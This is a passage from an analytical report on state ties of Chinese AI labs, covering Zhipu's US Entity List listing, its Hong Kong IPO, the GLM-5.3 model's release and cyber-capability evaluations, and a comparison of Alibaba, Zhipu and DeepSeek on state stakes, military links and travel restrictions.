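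Unlike the earlier state investments in Zhipu, those of March 2025 came soon after R1's release. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, had just become world-famous, and the city owned no stake in it. Other cities wanted a DeepSeek of their own, and Zhipu was looking for money. Because DeepSeek was not selling shares, its success may well have brought more state capital into Zhipu that spring than into DeepSeek itself.

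### The Entity List decision

The United States put Zhipu and nine related companies on the Entity List on 16 January 2025, four days before DeepSeek released R1. The government said they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research (Federal Register, 2025). By default, it refuses licences to export American technology to them.

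The rule that listed Zhipu names no PLA unit, contract or product, and the legal standard doesn't require one. A company can be listed if specific facts give "reasonable cause to believe" that it is involved in activities against American interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The interagency committee that later approved DeepSeek's listing can add a company by majority vote. Its members may have had good evidence, but because a significant risk is enough, Zhipu's listing does not establish that it had worked for the military.

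Zhipu said it strongly disagreed with the decision to add it to the US entity list (Report's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu strongly opposes inclusion in US export control entity* (2025)). It also said it had all the core technology it needed and expected no significant effect on its business, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) attributed the listing to Zhipu's closeness to the Chinese government. That is plausible, since state ties were the most visible difference between Zhipu and Moonshot or MiniMax at the time.

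The listing may also explain Zhipu's choice of chips. McFaul and Bresnick mention reports that Zhipu trains models on Huawei's chips, which DeepSeek tried and failed to do in 2025. A company that can't legally buy Nvidia's products has a strong reason to get Huawei's chips to work, whether or not Chinese officials ask it to.

In a June 2025 account of Zhipu's business abroad, OpenAI described the company as selling AI infrastructure to governments and state-owned companies in countries including Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kenya. It put state-backed investment in Zhipu at more than $1.4 billion, and argued that the aim was to establish Chinese systems and standards in emerging markets before American or European companies could establish theirs. OpenAI sells similar services to some of the same governments, so it had an interest in portraying its competitor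 as controlled by Beijing. Zhipu's foreign sales do fit Chinese policy, but a company on an American blacklist would look for customers in these countries anyway. The account contains no evidence that Chinese officials chose the countries, and sales to foreign governments do not show that Zhipu supplies the Chinese military.

### The Hong Kong listing and GLM-5.3

Zhipu's state ties did not get it a quick listing on the mainland. It began preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market in April 2025, but by mid-December it had turned to Hong Kong after China's securities regulator gave no feedback, according to an AI-generated timeline published by Caixin Global (2026). The regulator still had oversight, because Chinese companies must also file with it before listing in Hong Kong.

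Zhipu needed money badly. It lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 191 million, and spent 1.15 billion on computing services alone. Its Hong Kong listing on 8 January 2026 raised about $558 million, and the large investors who committed money in advance included state capital from Beijing, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The city's government celebrated the listing as proof that Beijing was at the front of the global race in large models (Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026)).

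Zhipu's market value rose from about $7.4 billion on its first day of trading to $95 billion in June. In July it sold another $4 billion of new shares, according to its lawyers at Linklaters (2026). Zhipu no longer depends on city governments for money, so any hold officials still have over it now comes more from regulation and old relationships than from funding.

Zhipu's models improved too. It released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights two weeks later. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found it better at hacking than any other open-weight model it had evaluated, and put it about four months behind the American frontier on its combined tests. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 completed a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as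 GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

Chinese officials had met Zhipu that summer to discuss limits on foreign access to the best models. They either allowed the company to publish this model or did not try to stop it, although many of Zhipu's shareholders answer to the state and the model had obvious military uses.

### The three labs side by side

| | Alibaba | Zhipu | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
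| First known state stake | 2012 | 2023, perhaps earlier | 2026 |
| Close to the world's best models | 2024 | 2025 | January 2025 |
| PLA contracts named in CSET's studies | None | None | None |
| US listing | 1260H list, June 2026 | Entity List, January 2025 | Entity List approved in 2025, unpublished by June 2026 |
| Travel approval for staff | Reported, 2026 | Not reported | Reported, 2026 |

The state held stakes in Alibaba and Zhipu before they succeeded at the frontier, but in DeepSeek only afterwards. A lab therefore does not need frontier success before the state will invest. The dates of success are judgement calls. Moving them by a year would not change the order at Alibaba, but it might at Zhipu if one counts GLM-130B as frontier success and ignores Tsinghua's early role.

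A state stake is a weak measure of control, however, because it may carry no votes, as at DeepSeek. Whether staff need permission to travel is a better measure, and the labs rank differently by it. At both Alibaba and DeepSeek, the reported requirement came after the lab had produced a leading model. Zhipu took state money earlier than DeepSeek but has no reported travel requirement. Officials may feel less need to restrict people they already know well, or there may be a requirement that journalists haven't heard of.

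The three labs have no known difference in military direction, so comparing them can't explain it. None has a publicly known PLA contract. McFaul and Bresnick found military requests for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, but they don't name Zhipu's. Zhipu, the first of the three that Washington blacklisted on military grounds, therefore has the least public evidence of military demand. That may only be because R1 and Qwen are popular with contractors.

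The three labs are a small sample, and they are not independent of one another. Alibaba and its affiliate Ant own shares in Zhipu, and Tencent has invested in both Zhipu and DeepSeek. All three labs also went through the same events in 2025 and 2026, including R1's release, new American chip rules and the Manus affair. If officials tightened control over every lab after one of those events, each would show tighter control afterward, whatever it had achieved. It is also unclear whether a lab's success leads to state involvement or results from it. State money may have helped Zhipu succeed by paying for computing power.

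A more basic problem is that all three labs succeeded, so finding out whether success matters also requires looking at labs that failed, such as Baichuan, a Beijing start-up that once competed closely with Zhipu. State funds from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen joined Baichuan's 5 billion yuan round in July 2024. Within a year, Baichuan had largely stopped competing in general-purpose models to concentrate on medicine. The state bought into Baichuan as readily as into Zhipu, so its investments before R1 look like bets on the whole field. It is not publicly known whether Baichuan's engineers can travel more freely than DeepSeek's.
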